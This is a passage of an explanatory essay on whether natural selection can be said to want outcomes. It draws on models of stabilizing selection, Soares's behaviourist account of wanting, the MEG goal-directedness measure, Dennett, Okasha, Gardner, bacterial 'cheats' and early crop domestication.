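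An ω² of 9 is moderately strict. *Increase in body size is correlated to warmer winters*, a study of a songbird, uses a value of 20 to represent weak selection. At that value, selection in the cherry wood would close only about 2.4% of the gap each generation, and closing half of it would take about 29 generations.

The average doesn't usually settle exactly on the optimum. If the best date keeps moving, the average lags behind it. *Stability and response of polygenic traits to stabilizing selection and mutation* (2014) examines this lag for traits that many genes affect. Suppose the best date moves 0.1 units later every generation. The gap grows to two units and then stays there, because selection closes 5% of the gap each generation, and 5% of two units is 0.1. Mutations that mostly make trees flower earlier would also keep the average earlier than a fixed optimum.

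Chance also moves the average. According to *Mean fitness is maximized in small populations under stabilizing selection*, the average fluctuates around the optimum with a variance of ω²/2N_e, where N_e is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. With 100 such trees, the average is typically off by about 0.2 units, or a little over half a day, and with 10,000 it is off by about a tenth of that.

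### A thermostat or a ball in a bowl

The formula looks like the rule for a simple controller. The correction is proportional to the error, and a steady disturbance leaves a steady gap, as it does in many real controllers of this kind. The trees also reach the same flowering date from different starting dates and return to it after a disturbance. If this is enough for wanting, selection wants the trees to flower on the best date.

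But a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl of honey follows nearly the same equation. The ball moves at a speed roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom, ends up there from any starting point, and comes back if nudged. Hardly anyone thinks the ball wants to be at the bottom. So we can't tell from the equation whether selection is more like the thermostat or the ball.

Unlike the ball, the thermostat has a part that senses the temperature. If we hold a match to its metal strip, the heater stays off even as the room gets cold. Selection, like the ball, seems to have no such part. No tree or bird registers the wood's average flowering date. Each tree sets fruit or fails to because of its own date, and only a biologist works out the average.

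*Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* gives a more exact version of the formula and shows how little the average itself matters. The simple rule assumes that flowering dates follow a symmetrical bell curve. Suppose that most trees flower a little early and a few flower extremely late, so that the average falls exactly on the optimum. The error is then zero, and a controller that responded to it would do nothing. But the extremely late trees do worst, so selection removes a larger share of them than of the others, and the average moves earlier, away from the optimum. It may move back in later generations, but no part of the process detected that the average was already at the optimum.

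Someone could reply that a thermostat doesn't represent the temperature either, since its strip merely bends. Perhaps each tree's success or failure is a kind of sensor, and the wood has thousands of them. One problem with this reply is that trying to fool these sensors moves the optimum. If a forester covers the early trees on frosty nights, they set plenty of fruit and selection favours the early date, which is no longer wrong for trees with a forester. A match held to the thermostat, by contrast, leaves its setting at 70°F and makes it miss that temperature.

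Rosenblueth and colleagues also require purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. A rolling ball is passive, because gravity does the work. In the cherry wood, the trees and the birds supply the energy, and selection supplies none.

Another test is whether a process can get around obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a rock rolling downhill doesn't show wantlike behaviour, but that an object which kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would seem to want to reach the bottom. Selection, however, gets stuck. Suppose that thrushes swallow small cherries, deer eat very large ones, and medium cherries are too big for the thrushes and too small to interest the deer. A tree with very large cherries might leave twice as many offspring as any tree now in the wood. But a tree whose cherries are only slightly larger than its neighbours'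 leaves fewer, so selection keeps the cherries small. Chance may carry a small population through the medium sizes, but the advantage of very large cherries doesn't make this any more likely.

Selection has no foresight, so it isn't comparable to the cat that runs ahead of the mouse, but it may still be comparable to a thermostat, which can't let a room get colder now so that it will be warmer later. Selection's lack of foresight is therefore a weaker objection than its lack of anything that senses an error.

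Whether we see steering may depend on what we count as the system. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, treats behavior as goal-directed when many different starting states lead to a few end states. This means the system's entropy falls. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many arrangements the system might be in. Because the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, the information about where things started can't vanish, so it must end up outside what we count as the system.

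Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sits at a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left, so all the gas ends up on the left. If we look only at the gas, it seems to want to shrink. If we include the demon, whose memory now records where the molecules came from, the entropy hasn't changed and the goal disappears.

The same thing happens when owls catch the young bats that navigate badly. The species seems to get better at navigating, but Samengo observes that this is because we don't count the dead bats as part of the species. No bat learned anything from the owls. Likewise, no tree in the cherry wood changes its date to correct the average. A room that warms up is different, because the same air goes from cold to warm.

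Samengo concludes that observers create agents by deciding where their borders lie. That may go too far, since a thrush's skin is a less arbitrary border than a line around all the surviving bats. But if reaching a stable end were enough for wanting, the ball slowed by honey and the gas would have wants too, not just selection. If we require something that senses errors and a source of energy to correct them, the thrush and the thermostat meet the requirement but selection doesn't.

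### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Soares offers a stricter test that still doesn't depend on how a system works inside. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a 2023 post, he says that an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, even without knowing how it worked.

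Soares was answering people who found it reassuring that the AI of 2023 didn't seem to want much. He pointed out that it was also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and argued that these were nearly the same fact. As of late 2026, AI is no longer bad at long tasks, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Surprises come up during any long task, so whatever completes it has to return to the same target after each one, and this is what Soares means by wanting.

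One commenter objected that being good at answering "how would one get X?" isn't the same as wanting X. The same system would answer equally well if asked how to get Y, just as a locksmith can explain how to break into a house without wanting to break into one. Soares's supporters replied that we should look at the whole arrangement. If someone builds a machine that repeatedly queries such a system about how to get X and carries out each answer, the whole machine keeps steering towards X, even if the part that answers would work equally well for Y. Both sides can be right, because the objection is about the part that answers and the reply is about the whole machine.

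Soares says that a strong chess program shows some wanting in his sense, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves. Another commenter replied that the program does nothing to stop you from flipping the board over. It can overcome an opponent's legal moves, but no other kind of obstacle. So to say how much a system wants something in this sense, we have to say which obstacles it can overcome.

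Selection can overcome a few obstacles. It can counteract harmful mutations and return a displaced population to an optimum, but it can't cross the gap between small cherries and large ones. Its target also changes with the environment. If the frosts stop, the same process that made the cherries flower later will make them flower earlier. This is similar to the system that gives instructions for getting X or Y, depending on which you ask for.

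Selection doesn't reliably lead to more offspring, which counts against the defence that more offspring was always the real target. In a crowded field, a taller plant takes light from its neighbours, so taller variants spread. Once every plant is tall, none gains any light from its height, and each has put material into its stem that could have gone into seeds.

Soares himself separates what a process selects for from what its products want. He imagines aliens who watch early humans and conclude that they are trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Then humans invent birth control, revealing that they had wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to go together with having descendants. (One commenter thought careful aliens would have noticed sooner, since an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BCE contains contraceptive recipes.) Two different goals can produce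 the same behaviour for a very long time, until circumstances change and they lead to different behaviour.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) try to turn this kind of judgement into a measurement in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They begin from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict what a system does by supposing that it is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random.

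Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. The mouse can see which end and goes either left or right. Suppose that getting the cheese is worth +1 to it and missing the cheese is worth −1. These numbers are its supposed utility function, U. For one decision, the measure is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ log π*(D | S) − log(1/n) ]

where D is the direction in which the mouse goes, S is the side with the cheese and n is the number of options, here two. The mouse's actual behaviour is π, which gives the probability of each direction. The average E_π is taken over what the mouse really does. Each π* is a model of how a mouse pursuing this goal might behave, and we use whichever model predicts the mouse best.

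Real mice make mistakes, so the models cover every level of skill. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random behaviour that performs at that level, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. In this example, the model mouse picks each direction with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more reliably.

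Suppose that the actual mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also does so 80% of the time, which happens when β = log 2. With natural logarithms, the calculation is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

and random guessing scores log(1/2) = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum, and a mouse that chooses at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

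Now suppose we multiply the utilities by ten, to +10 and −10. The best-fitting β becomes ten times smaller, the predictions stay the same, and the score is still 0.19. The score should stay the same, because the units of utility are arbitrary, but this means that MEG doesn't measure how badly the mouse wants the cheese. A starving mouse and a slightly hungry one get the same score if they choose the cheese equally often. To tell them apart, we would need to add something the mouse has to give up to get the cheese, such as a warm nest at the other end of the corridor.

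MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. If a sheet of glass covers the cheese, both directions lead to the same result, so supposing that the mouse is trying to get the cheese doesn't help us predict where it will go. This property is sensible for a measure of steering but odd for a measure of wanting, because a woman watching a football match on television may badly want her team to win even though nothing she does will affect the score.

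The team also tested the measure on a simulated agent in a small grid, where it had to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. As they made the agent's behaviour more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for reaching the goal also fell, even though the agent played perfectly each time, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead used the method to find the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

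We can apply MEG to the cherry trees, although MacDermott and colleagues don't apply it to natural selection. We can treat each generation as one decision, in which the average flowering date moves either towards the optimum or away from it. If the effective population is only ten trees and the gap is four units, selection moves the average 0.2 units towards the optimum, and chance adds a random shift with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The average then moves towards the optimum about 81% of the time, and the score is about 0.21, slightly above the fallible mouse's. With a thousand trees, the average moves towards the optimum almost every time, and the score is 0.69.

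But a ball on the side of a bowl also scores 0.69 if we treat its direction as a decision. MEG measures how well a goal predicts movement, and gravity predicts the ball's movement just as well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables we choose. Any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. They describe the score as evidence about a system's goals, and suggest that examining its internal workings could have advantages over watching its behaviour.

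### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They say a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. Some of their examples are variations on the mouse. In one, the mouse is looking for cheese but there isn't any, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. In another, a stone replaces the mouse, and since it can't move, its best behaviour is the same as its random behaviour. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

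The complaint is fair if we want to know what the mouse wants, because a mouse searching an empty corridor for cheese may want it as much as any other mouse. It is weaker against MEG as a measure of steering, because a score of zero for the stone seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a possible remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which is to find out what a system can do and then see how fully it uses those capabilities in pursuit of the goal.

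Their questions about how to specify the goal are harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any piece? Would cream cheese do? Does it want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat it later? The mouse's behaviour in the corridor is consistent with any of these goals. Looking inside the mouse may not help, because researchers still have to decide which goal an internal state stands for.

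Experiments can settle some of these questions. If we swap the cheese for cream cheese and the mouse loses interest, we have learned something about what it wanted. Having to choose the variables doesn't make a measurement arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but everyone who measures it from the same place gets the same answer. With selection, however, people mostly disagree about which variables to choose. For example, someone who treats the average flowering date as a decision has already assumed that something is making that decision.

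Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the corridor. Each mouse watches the other and acts on what it expects the other to do. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it strategically. Some methods can account for both mice, but the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

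This problem also arises in evolution. If cherries become sweeter, more birds may learn to visit them, and the birds' tastes may change over many generations. The best sweetness then depends partly on how sweet the cherries already are. In the flowering example, the frost set θ at a fixed date, so it was easy to say what selection was supposed to be steering towards. When the trees and the birds keep changing what is best for each other, there may be no fixed value for selection to approach.

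## The view that agency is a useful way of describing selection

Biologists talk about what genes, organisms or selection want because it helps them work out what is likely to evolve. They are mostly not claiming to have found a mind or a sensor. On this view, whether selection wants anything depends on how useful it is to treat it as though it did.

### How the intentional stance works

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we find out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does in a rough way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at where its owner has set it, without knowing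 whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics.)

From the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it could have noticed. We then work out what it ought to want, starting with basics such as survival and food, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Suppose a thrush has just seen a cat settle under a cherry tree. We attribute to the bird the belief that the cat is there and the desire to eat without being eaten. We can then predict, without knowing anything about its brain, that it will feed somewhere else.

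Dennett says that treating something as an agent to predict its behavior works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals most of the time, and also on spiders, clams and even plants. Where storms come late in spring, he advises planting apple varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring". An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be fooled into taking a worse one, so you can protect a water pump by offering the lightning a better path.

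If lightning counts, it is hard to see what doesn't. Someone could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put and picked its beliefs and desires to fit. With people and animals, the stance gives us predictions that we often have no other practical way of making.

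This answer seems to make wanting depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything we do by tracking particles. They would have no more need to attribute wants to us than an engineer has to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it predicts successfully is an objective fact. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts.

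### From thermostats to people

On this view, a thermostat and a person differ only in degree. Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but they are hardly about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it an eye that could spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, each addition would reduce the number of other jobs it could do and make its inner states more definitely about the temperature of its room. Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" at which it starts to really represent the world.

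Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks Dennett may well be right about this, but points out that a blurred line can still have clear cases on either side. *Portia* spiders, for example, detour around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. They seem to study the ground and plan a route before setting off, but experiments show that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view. A researcher who took the intentional stance and credited the spider with a plan would correctly predict that it will reach its prey, but would misunderstand how it gets there.

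We can also take this stance toward selection, treating it as an agent that wants cherry trees to leave as many offspring as possible. We would correctly predict that the trees will evolve to flower later if late frosts become more common. But we would also predict that they will evolve very large cherries whenever these do better than small ones, and that crowded plants will stay short and put the energy they save into seeds. Both predictions can fail, for reasons given in the previous section. We could fix these predictions by adding that the agent is short-sighted and doesn't mind plants wasting growth on competition, but then we would be choosing its wants to fit what we already know, as with the lectern.

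### Organisms with a single purpose

Okasha accepts type 1 agential thinking, which treats organisms and other products of selection as agents, but rejects type 2, which treats selection itself as an agent. In a review with the same title as Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Robert Wilson illustrates type 1 with a cactus. A biologist might treat the cactus as an agent whose goal is to survive, and its spines as a strategy against animals that would eat it.

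When biologists describe organisms as agents in this way, they are explaining why a trait evolved, not what goes on inside the organism. The "goal" is the behaviour's evolutionary function. Female rats kill their malformed pups, and a biologist may say that the mothers know the pups won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say that the bees want the queen's offspring raised instead. Okasha thinks that the bee doesn't really want anything and is just responding to its hormones.

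Okasha's reason for not just saying "function" is that a trait has a function, but only a whole organism has a goal. Saying that an organism has a goal implies that its traits work together, which he calls unity of purpose. The traits must have evolved because they all contributed to one overall goal, the organism's fitness, which is roughly its success in leaving offspring. He compares this to human agency. If a man's goals constantly conflict and his actions defeat most of them, we can no longer say what he is trying to do.

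Parasites can break this unity. One species of liver fluke makes infected ants climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp themselves to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat them. The fluke must get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Although the ant's foraging helps the ant, its climbing helps only the fluke, so a biologist cannot explain the climbing by asking what the ant is trying to achieve.

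An organism's own genes can also conflict with each other. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome whose genes stop them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. Suppose an ordinary male has 100 offspring, 50 of them daughters who inherit his X. A male with the unusual X has only 80 offspring, but they are all daughters, so he passes on 80 copies of his X. The unusual X becomes more common even though the males that carry it have fewer young. Okasha thinks that most organisms suppress conflicts like this well enough for us to treat them as agents.

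Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (which supply the cell's energy) make the plant male-sterile, which helps those genes to spread. Okasha says that sterility is a goal of the genes and not of the plant. Wilson asks why we couldn't say that the plant tolerates the sterility, since we say that people want things despite their inner conflicts. He is right that there is no obvious cut-off. But asking how the mitochondrial genes get into the next generation helps to explain the sterility, and saying that the plant tolerates it doesn't.

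### The trouble with Mother Nature

Okasha objects to type 2 thinking because, as Veit explains, the picture of Mother Nature choosing traits encourages the common mistake of seeing selection as a directed process that leads to ever fitter and finally perfect organisms. His objection isn't that selection has no beliefs or desires, since a cactus has none either. According to Wilson, Okasha examined the main mathematical attempts to show that selection maximises fitness and found that they all rely on assumptions that sometimes fail.

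The killer X chromosome shows how badly we can be misled by picturing selection as a Mother Nature who wants the best for her flies. If nothing opposed the chromosome, it could keep spreading until females had hardly any males to mate with, and a Mother Nature with that aim would have stopped it at the start.

Okasha's condition of unity also counts against treating Mother Nature as an agent, although he states it for organisms. Selection gave the ant habits that keep it alive and gave the fluke a way to get the ant eaten. It favours the killer X, and it would also favour genes on other chromosomes that suppressed the killer X. An agent with all these wants would be working against itself almost everywhere. Saying that selection has a single purpose, to spread whatever spreads, does not solve the problem, because that purpose would fit any outcome, just as the lectern could be said to want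 to be wherever it is.

Dennett often talks in type 2 terms himself, and Veit notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended type 2. Veit thinks it can help people learning about evolution but probably does more harm than good.

### An optimum for whom

The biologist Andy Gardner thinks philosophers should pay more attention to how talk of agents helps working scientists. Okasha had remarked that science doesn't generally gain from treating things as if they had attributes they lack. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) replies that scientists do this all the time. They use point masses and perfectly straight lines, and their equations for a rabbit population allow for fractions of a rabbit. Gardner says all models are false, so we should ask whether they improve our understanding. He adds that people easily solve some logical problems when they are framed in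 terms of agents with goals, but get stuck on the same problems in other forms.

Okasha answered that a habit can be common among biologists without being useful, especially if it is nearly addictive. The fiction of Mother Nature also leads people to believe that evolution has a direction, whereas the rabbit equations don't lead anyone to believe in fractions of a rabbit.

Gardner also argues that biologists need the idea of an agent when they look for optimal traits. To predict how many eggs a thrush will lay, for example, a biologist might work out the best number and test whether thrushes lay more when food is plentiful. But the best number for the mother may not be the best for her mate or for the flock. Gardner concludes that a trait has an optimum only relative to an agent with a goal. He stresses that this doesn't imply that real traits are optimal.

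Gardner is right that we have to decide whose success to count, but whatever we choose need not be an agent. In the cherry wood, the best flowering date was the one that gave a tree the most offspring. There can be a best date without anything wanting to reach it, just as a bowl can have a lowest point.

Gardner thinks that evolutionary theory can tell us which agent to choose, and he relies on a result that R. A. Fisher published in 1930 and called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In a simple form, it says that the increase in average fitness due to selection in one generation is

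Δw̄ = V_A(w) / w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness and V_A(w) is the additive genetic variance, this time in fitness. Take the sweet and plain cherry trees from the start, with fitnesses of 1.1 and 1, at the point where each kind makes up half the wood. The average is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0025, so the average should rise by 0.0025/1.05, or about 0.0024. It does: in the next generation, 52.4% of the trees are sweet and the average fitness is 1.0524.

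Gardner values the theorem because it shows whose fitness is at stake, not because it implies perfect adaptation. In Fisher's version, the agent is the individual organism. If relatives affect one another's reproduction, a modified version keeps the organism as the agent but changes its goal to inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. In another version, a group can be the agent, but only if there is little or no selection among its members, as in a group of clones. Gardner also applies the approach to genes, treating each physical piece of DNA as an organism with its own inclusive fitness.

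According to Veit, Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. The cherry tree example supports Okasha. The calculation uses a number for each tree, but that number only measures how many offspring the tree leaves. The same arithmetic would work for computer files that a program copies at different rates, and nobody would conclude that the files were trying to get copied. The theorem also covers only the part of the change in average fitness due to selection. If a new disease reaches the wood, average fitness may fall while selection is still pushing it up.

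### Darwinian paranoia

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called agential thinking "something of a trap". He borrowed Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of explaining every evolutionary outcome by reasons, plots and strategies. He grants that talk of agents can help in some contexts, but it draws on the mental tools we use to deal with other people, and he thinks these are hard to stop using. Someone who has explained a trait by a hidden agenda may replace that agenda with another, but will be reluctant to accept a plain list of causes.

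Godfrey-Smith also thinks that agent talk subtly distorts the theory by leading people to look for something that persists. An agent can pursue a goal for thousands of generations only if it lasts that long. Organisms die, so people who think in terms of agents settle on genes, which persist as copies. But evolution needs only new individuals that resemble earlier ones. The same worry applies to the claim that a lineage of cherry trees wants to continue, since this makes a long series of different trees sound like one very old individual.

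Dennett replied in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), a set of reviews by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues that has the same title as Godfrey-Smith's book. He praised the book highly but said he had expected "a parade of Bad Examples", in which agent talk had misled biologists, and had found none. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith uses such talk himself, as when he describes one member of a group "dealing with this problem" by preventing the others from reproducing. Godfrey-Smith had complained that agent talk mixes the literal with the metaphorical. Dennett called the mixture "a feature, not a bug", because he sees no principled line between the two.

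### Two cases of helpful cheats

Veit tries to supply the missing examples with two from research on bacteria. In this field, a "cheat" is an organism that benefits from something other organisms produce without helping to produce it.

The first example is a 2014 experiment by Hammerschmidt and colleagues on *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The ancestral bacteria float separately in a beaker of broth. Mutations soon produce cells that make a glue, so daughter cells stay stuck to their parents. Making the glue takes resources and the cells are crowded together, which would normally put them at a disadvantage. But together they can attach to the wall of the beaker and form a mat across the surface, where there is more oxygen. Further mutations then produce cells that make no glue. They get the oxygen without using resources on glue, so they multiply until the mat falls apart.

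In 2010, Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that these glueless cells, which biologists would ordinarily see as a problem for the group, might also be the mat's way of reproducing. A mat stuck to a wall can't move, but a cell without glue can leave and start a new mat elsewhere. Hammerschmidt and colleagues found that groups whose life cycle included these cheats achieved higher fitness as groups than groups from which the cheats were purged.

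The other case concerns *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather into fruiting bodies when food runs out. Only some of the cells survive, as spores. Fiegna and colleagues reported in 2006 on a strain that couldn't make viable spores alone and survived starvation only by joining fruiting bodies with another strain. In the laboratory, this cheating strain caused cooperation to collapse. It then mutated from a cheat into a new, socially dominant type that could make spores without a host. The new mutations made its genes interact in new ways rather than simply reversing its original defects.

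Veit draws on the biologist Corina Tarnita's discussion of both cases. Tarnita recommends replacing "cooperator" and "cheat" with "producer" and "non-producer", which leave open whether the non-producers do harm. Because the reproductive role of cheats looks almost obvious in hindsight, Veit suspects that talk of agents made it harder to think of.

In the *Pseudomonas* case, the word "cheat" seems to have caused much of the mistake. It means not only that the cell makes no glue but also that this is bad for the group, which was wrong. Describing the agents differently might have exposed the mistake. If we treat the mat as an agent that wants descendants, we soon ask how something glued to a wall could have any, and a cell that can swim away is a good answer. Veit considers the possibility that biologists had merely misidentified the agents' roles, and admits that it is hard to tell in advance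 when the intentional stance will help.

We can learn even less about agent talk from the *Myxococcus* case. Tarnita complains that models of cooperation usually include just two fixed strategies and leave out new mutations. Renaming the strategies "producing" and "non-producing" wouldn't fix that. The case does count against talk of Mother Nature, though. The cheats spread because cheating gave them an advantage at the time, and the later mutation wasn't part of any plan. It would therefore be wrong to say that she let the bacteria cheat for a while so that they could become something better.

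Neither case shows that the vocabulary stopped anyone from making a discovery. Rainey and Kerr called their paper *Cheats as first propagules*, and Fiegna and colleagues put "an obligate social cheater" in their title. Both teams found an unexpected role for cheats while still calling them cheats. Other biologists may have missed such roles because of the word, but to show this we would need evidence of an idea they dismissed or never tested.

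### Seeing purposes in moving shapes

Even if agent talk rarely misleads experts, it may seem to explain more than it does. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film credited the moving shapes with intentions and, as Ball points out, also made up various plots and gave the shapes personalities. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, a practised ventriloquist, gets a similar effect by chatting with an orangutan puppet in his lectures. The audience can't help sensing that the puppet is aware, though everyone knows it isn't.

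Okasha suggests this tendency may explain why we group such different things as goal-directed. A tadpole turns into a frog, a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched, and an injured salamander regrows a leg. Biologists explain these in quite different ways, and understanding one doesn't help us understand the others. Perhaps all they have in common is that each reminds us of someone pursuing an aim.

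An impression of purpose can still be a useful clue, because it can lead us to look for a mechanism. Ball says that if lifeless particles moved as the shapes in the film do, we would expect them to be able to sense one another and adjust their movements. When we look for a mechanism behind selection, we find only the mechanisms of the trees and birds.

### What usefulness can establish

If treating something as an agent reliably improves our predictions, its behaviour has a pattern that we didn't invent, but that doesn't always tell us whose want it is. In the red fire ant, workers with a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it, probably after recognising them by smell. Wilson observes that we could say the gene wants to eliminate its rival, or just that the workers want to kill those queens. Gardner describes a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium either as an agent maximising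 its own inclusive fitness or as part of the whole body's response to infection. He considers both descriptions valid because they make the same predictions. Dennett could agree, since he allows that one real pattern doesn't rule out another. If both patterns are real, though, usefulness can't settle which agent has the want.

Desmond and Huneman propose a stricter test, which counts agency as dispensable if we can replace an explanation that mentions it with one that doesn't and still explain as much. By this test, we can drop Mother Nature from the story of the sweet cherry, because the fact that trees with sweeter fruit left more descendants explains just as much. The plainer explanation also lets us ask how many more descendants those trees left and how fast the sweetness spread.

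Dennett's argument about the Martians doesn't support attributing wants to selection, because biologists can already describe the pattern in selection without mentioning a want. The Martians missed a pattern because they described each movement of the stockbroker's fingers and nothing more general. The equations biologists use for selection are already general, since they leave out which bird ate which cherry and apply to any wood in which the trees differ in the same way.

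A thrush is harder to describe without mentioning wants. We may one day explain its flight around a branch entirely in terms of its nerve cells, but we would still need a way to say that it would have taken another route to the same cherry if the first had been blocked. "It wants the cherry" does this well. For Dennett, that is enough for the thrush to have a want. Okasha points out that no experiment could detect any further difference between really having a want and behaving in every way as if one did.

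People who think wanting requires a feeling, or a mechanism that senses errors, will still ask for evidence of one, which successful predictions don't always provide. For example, the electrician's advice about lightning would protect the pump just as well if lightning wants nothing.

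## Who or what chose the traits of crops

Crops are a harder test than wild cherries because farmers, unlike thrushes, could have wanted and planned the changes. Archaeologists and biologists disagree about how many of the changes in early crops the first farmers intended. If a crop can change in a useful direction without anyone intending it, we don't need a want to explain that direction.

### How harvesting changes a cereal

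When an ear of wild wheat ripens, it breaks into spikelets, small arrow-shaped pieces that carry the grain through dead leaves into the soil, where ants and rodents are less likely to eat it. Domestic wheat keeps its ear in one piece until someone threshes it. This suits a farmer but is ruinous for a wild plant, as Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022) explain in *When half is more than the whole*. In 20 years of surveys in Israel, they never found a completely tough ear on wild emmer, the ancestor of most modern wheat, though another botanist reported one such plant in 1974.

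Harvesting can reverse the advantage of brittle ears. Suppose ten plants in a thousand have tough ears and every plant bears the same amount of grain. People harvest with sickles late in the season, when the brittle ears have dropped half their grain. The ten tough plants supply ten plants' worth of grain and the other 990 supply 495 plants' worth, so the tough plants supply about 2% of the harvest, twice their share of the stand. If people sow some of this grain on fresh ground, and the seedlings take after their parents, about 2% of next year's plants will have tough ears.

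This can happen without anyone noticing the tough ears, but it depends on how people harvest and sow. If people eat everything they gather and return to the same wild stand next year, the new plants grow only from fallen grain, so tough plants lose out. If people beat the ripe ears over a basket, they mostly collect grain that comes loose easily. According to *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026), tough plants do well when people harvest late, cut systematically with sickles and resow each year from household stores. Saying that wheat wants to be sown would therefore be closer to the truth than saying it wants to be eaten.

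The harvesting tool may also matter. *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) examined 52 stone flakes from two Chinese sites, between 10,000 and 7,000 years old. Thirty had wear from cutting grasses and similar plants, and 28 of those also carried microscopic silica particles from rice. People at first used the flakes mostly as finger knives, to cut off the heads of rice as they ripened, and later mostly cut the stalks near the base, as with a sickle. A finger knife shakes less grain loose than a sickle, so it probably gives less of an advantage to plants that hold their grain. That would fit the remains from Huxi, a settlement of the earlier period, where only 8.7% of the rice was of this type.

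Wang and colleagues call harvesting a "selective agent", a common phrase in biology. It means only that harvesting makes some plants leave more offspring than others.

### What the first farmers intended

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which people set out to change a plant or an animal, from unconscious selection, in which they keep the individuals they value and change the breed without meaning to. Later writers defined the terms differently, as Jones, Kluyver and colleagues describe in *The Origins of Agriculture*. For example, Zohary (2004), in *Unconscious Selection and the Evolution of Domesticated Plants*, calls selection conscious whenever growers apply it for traits that interest them. He calls it unconscious when the changes follow automatically from moving a plant from the wild into a field.

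Suppose a woman sows grain from her fattest ears of wheat because she wants a good crop next summer, not because she wants a new kind of wheat. Her selection is unconscious by Darwin's definition and conscious by Zohary's.

Researchers have two rival accounts of how crops were domesticated in the Near East. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher think people who knew their plants well domesticated them deliberately and quickly, in one core area. Dorian Fuller, Robin Allaby and others think domestication took thousands of years, happened in many places and was largely unconscious.

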